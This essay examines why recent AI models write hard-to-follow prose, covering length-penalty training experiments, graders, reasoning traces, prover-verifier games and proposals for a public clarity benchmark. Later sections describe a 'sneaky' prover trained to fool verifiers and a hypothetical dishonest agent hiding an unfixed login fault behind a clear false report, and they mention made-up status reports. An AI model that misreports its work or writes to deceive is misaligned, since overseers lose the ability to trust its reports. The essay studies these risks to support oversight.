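Overexposure also can't easily explain why the two researchers disliked the 2026 uses of "rather than" so much more than the old ones. They read the old and new uses mixed together, so on average they had seen the phrase as many times before reading a new use as before reading an old one. They were no more likely to mark a use when the phrase appeared again nearby. One of them felt that the phrase grew more annoying as the work went on, but didn't mark it more often.

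This evidence is limited because both readers expected to dislike the newer uses and, although they didn't know the source, could tell that a sentence was new if it mentioned a recent model. Another colleague who marked a small sample was annoyed by 12 of 16 uses from 2019 and 17 of 26 from 2026, so some people apparently dislike the phrase whoever writes it.

Overexposure is least convincing as an explanation for confusion. People usually find a construction easier to read after seeing it many times, and Clark and colleagues suggest that readers may get used to some of the models' odd sentences. If overexposure caused the confusion, newcomers would find the prose clearer than heavy users do. But "calendar it" is probably strangest the first time someone reads it, and Dana Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper unreadable on the evening she first saw it.

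### Taking the tics out

When one tic becomes less common in a model's writing, a similar one may become more common. Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol write papers from 2026 abstracts, then revise them in response to a critical review. "Rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, but the pattern "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94, so the total went up slightly. The model rarely replaced one with the other in the same sentence. The review hadn't mentioned either phrase, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone told a model to stop using "rather than", but it's a reason to count more than one phrase.

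Removing a verbal tic may not make the text easier to understand, even if no other tic replaces it. The agent's report that "HyDE is +2.1 on science but -2.2 on legal" has no "delve", no "rather than" and no dash, but it would still baffle a user who has never heard of HyDE, because it doesn't define the term.

Removing a tic can also remove useful information. Suppose a user thinks her program fails because of a bug in the file reader. The model replies, "The bug isn't in the file reader but in the cache." An editor who cuts every "not X but Y" would leave only "The bug is in the cache." The user might then fix the cache and keep looking for a second bug in the file reader.

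## How training for correct answers can make prose harder to read

Developers surely don't want a model to write "calendar it" or to refer to a paper as R07, so these habits are probably side effects of training meant to improve something else. A university that promotes lecturers for their research gives them little reason to explain things well. Similarly, if training rewards a model only for right answers, a clear explanation gets no more reward than a baffling one.

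This indifference doesn't fully explain why the prose gets worse, because a model starts with habits learned from human writing. One suggested cause is that developers penalize length, which pushes the model to compress. Others are that graders see more than the reader will, that models get too much practice writing for other models, and that working language from their reasoning traces carries over into their answers. Researchers have tested the length penalty in an experiment on one small model. The other three are conjecture, although each fits some observations.

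### A charge for every word

Long answers cost more money and use up the context window. Clark and colleagues, for example, paid $55 per million tokens of Fable 5's output. Developers therefore have a reason to deduct a little reward for each token. Clark and colleagues suspect that this kind of pressure has led the strongest models to pack information too tightly.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. Each task gave the model the parts of an event and their roles. In one, the action was "mail", the person acting was "he", the object was "a book" and the recipients were "the kids". The model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids", which is one token longer. A program accepted either version, as long as it was a single sentence with every phrase in the right role. The reward was:

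reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) − λ × (number of tokens)

Here λ is the length penalty, which Clark and colleagues set at 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. At 0.1, a correct sentence of ten tokens receives zero reward. They trained the model at each setting with and without a penalty for drifting from its original word choices, and repeated every run three times with different random seeds.

Without the restraint, the models left out an optional "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions they had practised, at every penalty above zero. Nobody had told them to be brief or pointed out that a shorter form existed.

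People drop "that" too, but they are more likely to keep it when the next words are hard to predict. In "She knew the answer was wrong", a reader may briefly think that she knew the answer, then have to reinterpret the sentence at "was". Adding "that" after "knew" prevents this. Always leaving it out saves words but makes sentences like this one harder to read.

Some of the runs with no penalty and no restraint ended up always using the short form and others never used it, though they differed only in their random seed. Training can therefore settle on one form by accident even when the reward treats both equally. This may help explain why models from different developers have such different verbal tics, though the experiment didn't test that.

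### How one extra token can cost as much as a mistake

Even a hundredth of a point can affect a model's grammar because the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers only with one another. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes the words in above-average answers more likely and the words in below-average answers less likely.

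Suppose the model writes four correct answers, two of 10 tokens and two of 11, with a penalty of 0.01 per token. The average reward is 0.895. Many versions of GRPO also divide each score by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are and is 0.005 here.

| Answer | Reward | Score without dividing | Score after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10 tokens | 0.90 | +0.005 | +1 |
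| Correct, 11 tokens | 0.89 | −0.005 | −1 |

Now suppose all four answers have 10 tokens, but two are wrong. The right answers get a reward of 0.90 and the wrong ones get −0.10, so the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.50. Dividing gives the right answers +1 and the wrong ones −1, the same scores as before. Division therefore makes an extra "that" in a group of correct answers count as heavily as a wrong answer in a mixed group.

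Clark and colleagues left out the division for this reason, so the scores in their experiment would be +0.005 and −0.005, a hundred times weaker than the signal from a wrong answer in the mixed group. These small scores still produced a nearly total preference for short forms, presumably because they pushed in the same direction throughout 500 rounds of training. A developer who includes the division might get the same effect sooner.

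The same arithmetic suggests how greater capability could make prose worse. When every answer in a group is correct, only length distinguishes them in training. With this experiment's groups of 16 answers, a model that answers correctly 90% of the time will get all 16 right in about 19% of groups, if its mistakes are independent. At 99% accuracy, that rises to 85%. So as a model gets better at a set of problems, more of its training rewards brevity. Developers can avoid this by moving on to harder problems, and there is no direct evidence that any released model's prose has worsened this way.

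### What holds the wording in place

The reward in this experiment doesn't measure readability, so only the restraint protects it. The restraint deducts reward when the model's next-word probabilities move away from those of the original model. Since the original learned from human writing, this keeps some of the variety in how people write.

Clark and colleagues derive how far a penalty should shift the model if training runs to its best possible end:

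odds of the short form = original odds × e^(λ × tokens saved / β)

β is the strength of the restraint, which they set at 0.04. If the original model uses a short form half the time and it saves one token, the formula gives:

| Length penalty (λ) | Share of short forms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

These predictions assume ideal training, but the real runs moved in the same direction, and the rise was more gradual than in the runs without the restraint. If β is zero, the formula has no solution, and the shift continues as long as training does. Whether a length penalty harms a model's prose may therefore depend as much on the strength of the restraint as on the size of the penalty.

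### How far the habit spread

A model may learn to drop "that" after "knew" without learning to shorten other constructions. Clark and colleagues tested for broader compression by asking the trained models to choose between short and long forms of constructions that weren't in the training.

| Short form | Long form | Did the penalty increase the short form? |
|---|---|---|
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | Yes |
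| spoke up so everyone could hear | spoke up so that everyone could hear | Yes |
| noticed the old house's roof | noticed the roof of the old house | Only without the restraint |
| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | No, it was near its maximum already |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | No |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No |

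The habit of dropping "that" spread reliably to other uses of the word but hardly at all beyond them. This weakens the case that a length penalty explains all the hard sentences in the previous section. Calling a failed test "verified red" or writing that a conversation is eating its own tail is very different from dropping "that". A frontier model gets far more training on far more varied tasks, so it might learn a more general habit of compression, but this experiment doesn't show that it would.

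The result may also not scale in other ways. The 24 runs took about 31 hours on a single graphics chip, and the model's answers were capped at 64 tokens. Clark and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that the ideal study would follow frontier models through their training, which outsiders can't do. They also didn't test whether anyone found the short forms harder to read. Most of the short forms in the table are clear, and a style guide would recommend "to catch the train" over "in order to catch the train".

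### Human raters who like long answers

A 2024 study by Singhal and others found that reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to reward longer outputs. Clark and colleagues cite this study and conclude that any pressure to compress outputs more plausibly comes from rewards for verifiable answers.

A long answer can still be dense. If raters prefer answers that cover more points, and another part of training penalizes each token, a model could do well on both by fitting more points into the same number of words. The user would then get a long answer written in shorthand. This is only a guess about how the two rewards combine, but it would fit the complaints about Claudish, which cover long reports as well as short ones.

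A model's prose may also be terse because its developer wanted brevity, perhaps without foreseeing how it would affect a reader with a hard problem. In The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (May 2026), a Claude user wrote that the new model had become harder to follow on complex work. According to the post, Anthropic's release notes promised a more direct tone and answers whose length depended on the task's complexity. The post is one person's impression and isn't evidence of how the model was rewarded in training.

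### Graders that have seen all the work

When a program can't check a task, developers often have another model grade it. Some people who work with coding agents suspect that these graders read the whole record of a job, including every file and command, and that agents therefore learn to write as though the user had read it too.

One report compared a search method's results with a weakness described in "R07", a label for a paper. A grader with the full record can look up R07 and confirm that the comparison is fair, so the report gets full marks. Replacing the label with the paper's title would not raise the score. With a length penalty of 0.01 per token, a title 12 tokens longer than the label would lower the clearer report's score by 0.12. A grader that could read only what the user had read would be unable to identify R07 and could mark the report down.

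Models already tend to reuse labels from their context, so the habit could persist simply because such a grader didn't penalize it. The hypothesis therefore requires very little, which makes it plausible but also hard to test from outside.

The evidence is indirect. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a judge that hadn't seen the agents' work failed 54% of their replies. A judge with the full record would presumably have failed fewer, because it could have looked up the labels, but the study didn't include one. Different kinds of grader in training could explain the large differences between models in that study, but so could almost any other difference in how their developers trained them. A proper test would train two copies of a model with graders that differed only in what they could read, then give both copies' reports to people who hadn't seen the work.

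The hypothesis explains missing context much better than it explains strange sentences. "Sometimes chaos has a 1099" came from a casual chat in which the user had seen every message, so a grader would have had no extra context, and reading the whole chat doesn't make the sentence any clearer.

### Practice in writing for other models

Models now read much of what an agent writes. The agent hands part of a job to another agent, leaves notes for itself to use after its context window fills up, and explains its work to model graders. Training can reward this writing based on how well the model that reads it then performs.

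Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, said on September 23, 2026 that this is the main reason for Claudish. He was answering the question of why Opus 4.6 had been the last Claude model to write really well. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his explanation in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse", 2026).

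Kernion said that Anthropic had put more emphasis on mathematics and code in the models after Opus 4.6 and had trained them heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models. They learned to write for the psychology of language models instead of for people. He compared them to people who talk only to others like themselves and develop a way of speaking that works well within the group but is hard for outsiders to follow. Language models have a much larger working memory than people and notice finer details, so text that suits them is too dense for a human reader.

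He traced the problem to the rewards in reinforcement learning, some of which favour explanations that help models and others explanations that help people. In his view, the more a developer trains a model on mathematics and code, the more the developer has to reward concise, readable explanations to compensate.

Independent research supports the idea that models and people need different things from a text. Clark and colleagues point out that a modern language model can attend fully to a very large context, while people lose detail from memory and struggle when related words are far apart. When researchers use language models to predict how long people will spend on each word, larger models often do worse than smaller ones, and limiting a model's memory improves its predictions. A strong model is therefore a poor substitute for a human reader, and a reward based on what it can follow will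 miss a lot of what slows people down.

This makes Kernion's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that writing for models changed Claude's prose. He is better placed than any outsider to know what changed in the training, and his account is the strongest evidence for this cause, but IT之家 reports no measurements to support it. The emphasis on mathematics and code and the practice in writing for models changed at about the same time, so telling their effects apart would require separate training runs.

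The evidence for the decline is also mainly opinion. The complaint about Opus 4.7 fits his timing, but Clark and colleagues didn't survey Opus 4.6, so their counts can't show whether later models use more of the hard sentence features than Opus 4.6 did.

Anthropic's staff sometimes saw Claude Mythos Preview leave out context that other agents needed when it delegated work to them. This fits less well with the idea that Claude had become good at writing for other models, since its instructions to them should then at least be complete. Perhaps that model had learned the dense style but not the separate skill of judging what context its reader lacked.

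Kernion was more pleased with Opus 5.5, saying he hadn't been so satisfied with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, though he didn't call it better than Opus 4.6. The counts by Clark and colleagues also show an improvement on Opus 5. The model didn't become less capable in exchange, as Anthropic's system card reports gains over Opus 5 in coding and in mathematical and scientific reasoning.

This is fairly good evidence that the trade-off can be avoided, but weaker evidence about how the developers improved the prose, because Anthropic hasn't published an otherwise identical Opus 5.5 trained without the new rewards. Comparing two released models also can't rule out that the model might have been even more capable if some of the effort that went into readability had gone into mathematics.

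### Working language in the final answer

Training puts even less pressure on reasoning traces to be readable. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so the text before it only has to help the model get there. Abbreviations and invented names aren't penalized if they work. The same model then writes the answer for the user, and some of these habits may carry over.

The engineer behind slhck.info thought Claude's reports sounded like an AI proving its reasoning instead of informing a reader, almost as if its reasoning had spilled into the part meant for the user. The reports contain phrases such as "the prior runs the other way" and "it does not survive contact with the source data", which sound like someone checking an argument.

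The post also hints at a different explanation, noting that prose isn't code and that Claude tends to make small, precise edits to documents. A programmer fixing a bug should usually change as few lines as possible, but a model that fixes a false claim in a report the same way may leave the old structure in place and add a correction beside it. The report would then contain rebuttals of an earlier draft, even if nothing from the trace leaked into it.

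Reasoning text does occasionally appear in the answer itself. Three of the 70 essays that Kimi K2.5 wrote for Clark and colleagues began with reasoning text, followed by the marker that is supposed to separate reasoning from the answer. The researchers removed this text before counting anything. It looks like a formatting fault, which is a different problem from an answer that contains no stray reasoning but is written in the style of a reasoning trace.

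The Olmo models fit the hypothesis better, since the answers from the version that writes a reasoning trace also had more of the features that make sentences hard to read. But that version was also trained differently, so the rewards alone could have produced its style.

If strong models are developing a private working language, other readers should have trouble using it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this with weaker models as the readers. The researchers collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They cut each trace off at various points and gave the first part to a small model, which had to finish the problem. A trace scored higher the more often the small model reached the right answer, averaged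 across all the cut points. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all the large models had solved.

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 on this measure. Short traces weren't necessarily helpful either. Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest, averaging 686 tokens, and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716 and came second. This supports the worry about penalizing length, since a short trace can leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

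Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its traces, or −0.37 after adjusting for length. This suggests a modest trade-off, but the result depends on how the correlation is calculated. Ranking the 12 models by overall accuracy and by trace usefulness gives a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. Kimi K2 Thinking, which ranked third or tied for third in accuracy, had the most useful traces.

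The readers in this study were also small language models, which may stumble over different things than people do. A small model may need a missing step spelled out, as would a person who has forgotten algebra, but the person can also look something up or notice that a label makes no sense. The study didn't examine the models' final answers, so it shows that some strong models' working text is hard for small models to use, but not that users have the same difficulty with the answers they read.

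Answers may not simply inherit what is in the trace. In Young's experiments with hints, most traces mentioned the hint but most final answers left it out, so the models were filtering the content. They may still carry over the style. Researchers could test this by training a model to write more readable traces, without changing the rewards for its answers, and seeing whether the answers also became more readable. Outsiders can't compare traces with answers for many of the models people complain about. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini because their developers release only summaries of the traces.

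### The kind of training matters as well as the subject

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, found that whether training only on mathematics harms a model's language depends on the training method. This suggests that rewarding correct answers is not enough by itself to cause the damage.

The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the correct answer. Two others learned by imitating solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B that ended in the right answer. One was trained on solutions with long reasoning, and the other on solutions without it. The researchers then tested all the copies on mathematics and on four other areas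 that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | Following instructions | Average of the four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 27.7% | 69.2% | 45.7% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 53.8% | 70.0% | 53.2% |
| Imitated solutions with long reasoning | 49.8% | 42.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitated solutions without long reasoning | 32.3% | 41.4% | 29.0% |

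The copy trained by reward improved the most at mathematics and slightly on the other tests, while the copies trained by imitation got much worse on those other tests. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing reasoning models and found the same general pattern, although those models differ in many other ways.

Instruction-following matters for communication because a user who asks for two plain sentences wants exactly that. On this test, models that got better at mathematics through rewards followed instructions as well as before, while those that improved through imitation became much worse at it. People who blame reinforcement learning for bad prose may therefore be wrong, or only partly right. These results are a reason to also examine the practice of training models on text written by other models.

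Reinforcement learning also changed the model's wording less than imitation did. Huan and colleagues compared the words each copy chose with those the original model would have chosen. On mathematics problems, the copy trained with reinforcement learning mostly changed its use of logical words such as "But" and "So". The copy that imitated long reasoning changed many kinds of words, including many unrelated to the task.

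However, none of these tests measured how clear the writing was. They checked whether answers were right or met the stated requirements, and an answer can pass those checks and still be hard to read. The copy that imitated long reasoning got only 1.7% on the conversation test, which suggests that some of its answers were in a form the test couldn't match, so the scores may exaggerate how much it forgot.

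These results are compatible with those of the length-penalty experiment. Huan and colleagues rewarded correct answers and didn't describe a length penalty, while the strongest effects in the other experiment came from adding one. Together, the studies suggest that rewarding correctness may do little harm until something else in the training penalizes readable wording. To test this, researchers could add a length penalty to the mathematics training and have people read the resulting models' explanations without knowing which model wrote each one.

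## What makes models communicate better, and its limits

Claude Opus 5.5 is the best-documented case of a language model becoming easier to read. Oberoi reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (2026) that Anthropic released it on September 22, 2026, after users raised concerns about how its predecessor, Opus 5, communicated. The new model is also better at its work. In a test described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it cut a web app's loading times in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved.

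### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 compared

The most relevant comparison for readers is by Clark and colleagues, in which hard-to-read features were counted using seven measures in each of three settings. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of the 21 counts. If the two models wrote equally difficult sentences and each comparison were a coin toss, Opus 5.5 would score lower on at least 19 counts about once in 9,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme because the measures overlap. For example, an unusual word pair counts towards two of them.

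In eight of the comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals for the two models didn't overlap. This is a stricter standard than an ordinary significance test. If two estimates are equally precise, the gap between them has to be about 1.4 times as large to meet it. Some of the other eleven improvements may therefore be real too, although the samples were small.

Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing models, compared the two models' replies from August and September. Ten of its 12 measures moved in the direction it considers better, according to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* ("Fewer signs of AI writing", 2026).

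| Arena's measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Average words per sentence | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Average words per answer | 453 | 481 |

Dividing the averages gives about 48 sentences per answer, up from 37. That fits the suspicion that Opus 5 put too much in each sentence, but replacing dashes with full stops would also raise the count without making the ideas easier to follow. Clark and colleagues adjusted for sentence length when they measured the gaps between linked words, so shorter sentences alone can't explain an improvement on that measure.

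Opus 5.5 has almost as many verbal tics as Opus 5, but some of them are different. In an update to his study of these tics, Druck found 2,548 words, phrases and patterns that Opus 5.5 uses at least twice as often as human writers do, 4% fewer than the 2,666 he found for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has mostly dropped "is genuinely", which Opus 5 used 26 times as often, but it writes "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did. It also writes "this matters" 116 times as often as people do.

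A count of tics can hide progress, because a phrase that falls from 20 times the human rate to three times is still counted. Druck's other measures improved more. The difference between the model's overall word frequencies and those of human writers fell by 19%, from 0.064 to 0.052, where 0 means identical. Word order doesn't affect this measure, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would score as identical.

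Druck also measured mannered prose, which means metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Opus 5.5 scored 37% lower than Opus 5, dropping from about 2.5 times the human score to 1.6 times. Opus 5 was the judge, so if it tends to overlook its own mannerisms, the real improvement is larger. Franzen notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) that every model got the same prompt, with no request to avoid tics. These figures therefore describe how the models write by default.

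None of the three comparisons tested whether anyone understood Opus 5.5 better. The testimony is favourable, but most of it comes from early testers whom Anthropic quoted at the launch. One of them, a software engineer at the finance company Ramp, said the model "writes like a good colleague". Anthropic's Jackson Kernion was more restrained and didn't rank it above Opus 4.6. IT之家 quotes him calling this a hard problem that Anthropic will keep working on.

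### Other recent models

Six days after Opus 5.5, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, and said that it too writes more clearly than the previous generation. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model scored 70.6% on a demanding coding test, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5. If Anthropic is right about the writing, this is a second case in which capability and communication improved together.

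The Fable models, which Anthropic recommends for the hardest jobs, have had more trouble communicating clearly. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) called the first Fable "slow and hard to understand" but found Fable 5.1 different and more powerful. However, Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists long, dense prose among the behaviours developers may need to correct.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic as saying testers found it clearer than past Fable models. He would use it for very difficult or very long tasks, but he still edits with Opus 5.5, which he considers better at that. Editing someone else's text differs from explaining one's own work, so his preference is weak evidence about Fable's reports. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has a section on how to make final reports easy to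 follow, which is stronger evidence that they can be unclear.

Druck's figures for OpenAI's models are mixed. GPT-6 Astra's word choice is 8% further from human writing than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its mannered-prose score is only 1.2 times the human score, lower than Opus 5.5's. A model can apparently write fairly literal prose with an unusual vocabulary, and the literal prose probably matters more to a reader who wants to understand a report.

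### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

Developers can also train a model to write for a reader less able than itself. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school word problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

One study found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging solutions from a heavily trained model as from a less heavily trained one. This is more direct evidence of a trade-off than the length-penalty experiment, because the training that made the model more accurate also made its solutions harder for people to follow. The study covers only one training method and very simple mathematics, and Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can avoid the trade-off.

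Their remedy was a game between two models, which repeats these steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct from examples labelled right or wrong.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
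3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions and their true labels added.

Suppose pencils cost $2 for three and the problem asks for the price of twelve. A helpful prover might write that twelve pencils make four groups of three, and four groups at $2 each cost $8. A sneaky prover might use harmless-looking rounding, writing that one pencil costs about 70 cents, so twelve cost $8.40. After accepting a few such wrong answers, the verifier learns to give lower scores to solutions with rounded prices, and the helpful prover does better by avoiding them. Without the sneaky role, the prover might learn to get solutions accepted just by using a confident tone.

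As the game went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and people became better at judging its solutions, even though training had used only a small model as the reader. But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training for clarity as well as correctness also raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

That trade-off may be avoidable. A developer could leave the problem-solving to one model and train another to rewrite its solutions for the verifier, so the solver never has to compromise. However, the rewriter would need access to the solver's work, or it couldn't fill in missing information that only the solver had.

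Mathematics also has less need for the game now, because Lean checks a formal proof far more reliably than a small language model can. For a result like the Unique Games Conjecture, the reward would therefore have to measure whether a reader can follow and use the argument. Roytburg and colleagues' test, in which a small model had to finish a problem from part of a stronger model's working, comes closer to measuring that, but it would be easy to exploit as a training reward. The stronger model could state the answer in its first line, and the small model would copy it without learning anything.

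### Why a weak model is a poor stand-in for a person

A small model and an uninformed person can fail to understand the same text for different reasons. A professor of computer science could follow an argument about search methods, but she can't tell which paper "R07" is if she never saw the list. A small model that has the list can look up the label but then get the arithmetic wrong. If a developer rewarded Fable for writing so that a small model with the same files could understand it, Fable might learn to spell out the arithmetic but keep the unexplained label.

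Kirchner and colleagues' results with people show that the objection isn't decisive for word problems, where everything the reader needs is on the page. The objection is much stronger for reports on long jobs.

For those, a better stand-in is a capable model that hasn't seen the work. The judge in Jiang and colleagues' study was such a model, and its verdicts usually matched those of people. It would catch the unexplained label but would probably miss sentences that are merely too dense, because strong models process dense text much better than people do. A developer who wants to fix both faults may therefore need two kinds of grader, and should still occasionally check the results on people.

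### Asking for clear prose

Users can tell a model how to write instead of waiting for better training. The simplest request is for plain English. Anthropic goes further and instructs Fable 5 to keep a report short by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, and to write the rest in full sentences. Otherwise, a model might save words by shortening "The cache keeps an expired login token, so the server refuses the request" to the less readable "cache → stale token → 401".

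Anthropic also advises users to say what the larger task is, who it's for and what those people need to do with the result. The company says Fable 5 tends to perform better when users give the reason for a request.

An instruction seems to work best when it tells the model what to change. DAIR.AI Academy's *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* notes that "be concise" gives a goal but doesn't identify which phrases to remove. The tutorial recommends a paragraph by Anthropic that defines mannered prose and gives examples, such as "a dial worth turning" for "a parameter worth varying". It then edits a sentence about a budgeting app so that, instead of giving a budget "a clearer runway", automatic imports can save the user time.

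This edit also shows that the metaphor is ambiguous. In business, a runway is how long the money will last, so a customer could reasonably have thought the app would stretch her budget. Anyone rewriting such a sentence has to know or guess what the writer meant.

Specific instructions also seem to help, though there are few measurements. Explicit lists of what a reply should contain or do improved the replies of the agents in Jiang and colleagues' experiment and of GPT-4o as a tutor in *MathTutorBench*. Models judged the replies in both studies, and even with the list, more than four in ten of the agents' replies were unusable.

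Anthropic reports a larger effect for honesty. It suggests that developers tell Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against its tool results. In its tests, this instruction nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The guide gives no comparable figures for readability.

Instructions written for one model can also make a later model communicate worse. Some earlier models gave so many updates that developers told them to save their findings for the final response. Fable 5.1 gives fewer updates by default, so the same instruction can leave users without any for minutes at a time. Its final message sometimes covers only the last step. Anthropic tells developers to delete such instructions before adding new ones, and to ask for a final summary that makes sense to someone who has read nothing else. It also warns that detailed instructions written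 for older models can lower the quality of Fable 5's work.

Having a model think more doesn't replace a good instruction. Fable 5.2 has a setting that controls how much effort it puts into a task, but Anthropic says the setting barely changes the length of its replies, so a user who wants a fuller explanation has to ask for one.

Like the supervisor of the Django project, though, she may not know what to ask for. She could give the report to a second agent that has seen only her messages, and have it list what it can't understand. Anthropic recommends using agents with a fresh context to check work, because they tend to do better than a model criticising itself. But the second agent would find only gaps that are visible in the text.

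### A public test of clear technical writing

Developers improve what they can measure, and clear writing is hard to measure. Some people who work on AI safety therefore want an independent group to build a public test of how clearly models write. The test could start from existing tasks in which models summarise technical material, and add detailed marking criteria from skilled writers.

If a company published its own communication test, people might suspect it of writing down the principles it trains its models on. A public test would let developers compete openly and would show the firms that sell training data what examples to produce.

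Part of such a test already exists. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on eight aspects of personality. One is whether their replies are well structured, are easy to scan and begin with the answer. The ranks, which run from 1 to 100, are relative, so a model could come top even if readers found every model's replies confusing. Readers may also be unable to understand a reply that is easy to scan.

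Supporters of a test make the larger claim that clear writing would help people keep control of AI systems. As models do work that people can't follow directly, people will depend on models to explain what other models have done. Developers will also be tempted to stop checking the work themselves once doing so slows everything down. Clear reports would delay this by letting people check faster.

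Clear writing might also make dishonesty easier to spot. Suppose 100 reports are confusing because the model writes badly and 10 because it is hiding something. A supervisor who investigates one of these reports has about a 9% chance of finding concealment. If better writing makes 90 of the badly written reports clear, her chance rises to 50%.

The weakness in this argument is that a dishonest model wouldn't have to write confusing reports. If it had learned to write well, it could conceal the problem with a clear false statement, and the 10 suspicious reports would disappear from her pile too. Suppose an agent has fixed a login fault for most users but not all. It could write "The login fault is fixed", which is false, or "Some users still can't log in", which is true. Criteria that reward only clarity would give both sentences full marks, and raters who like good news might prefer the false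 one.

A test could guard against this by asking readers questions about what happened and marking their answers against the full record, as Xu and colleagues did with coding agents' reports. The false sentence would lose marks because readers would believe it and answer wrongly. The test would also catch harmful omissions if someone thought to write a question about them. It would cost a lot more than having a model apply a list of criteria, but the cheaper method can reward explanations that don't help people, as it did in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*.

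Persuasion is harder to guard against. The same game that taught the helpful prover to be clear also made the sneaky prover better at fooling people, so a developer can't easily train a model to explain clearly without some risk of training it to mislead. A writer who knows which steps a reader will question can explain those steps or avoid drawing attention to them. Clearer models might also be easier to hand work to, so businesses could adopt them faster, leaving less time to deal with other risks.

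These objections seem to be good reasons to score truth alongside clarity, but not to leave models hard to understand. A confusing report doesn't protect anyone from deception, because the supervisor has to trust the agent without knowing what it said.

### Whether smarter models will fix this unaided

There is some reason to think bad writing will disappear as models improve. Stronger models generally helped people more in the study by Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, and a model that can better estimate what its reader knows should write better for that reader.

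Claude's recent history suggests that capability alone isn't enough to make a model communicate well. By Kernion's account, the writing got worse as the models became more capable and recovered when Anthropic changed the rewards, so we can't tell from Opus 5.5 whether it would have recovered without that change. Fable 5, though more capable than the earlier Opus 4.8, still needed a page of advice on making its reports readable.

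Poor communication seems easier to fix in more capable models. Anthropic says that Fable 5 follows instructions well enough for a short request to work as well as a list of every fault to avoid. But someone still has to make that request or build it into the training. Until developers reward clear explanations as consistently as correct answers, a smarter model may still send the user a report full of labels even when it can explain its work clearly.
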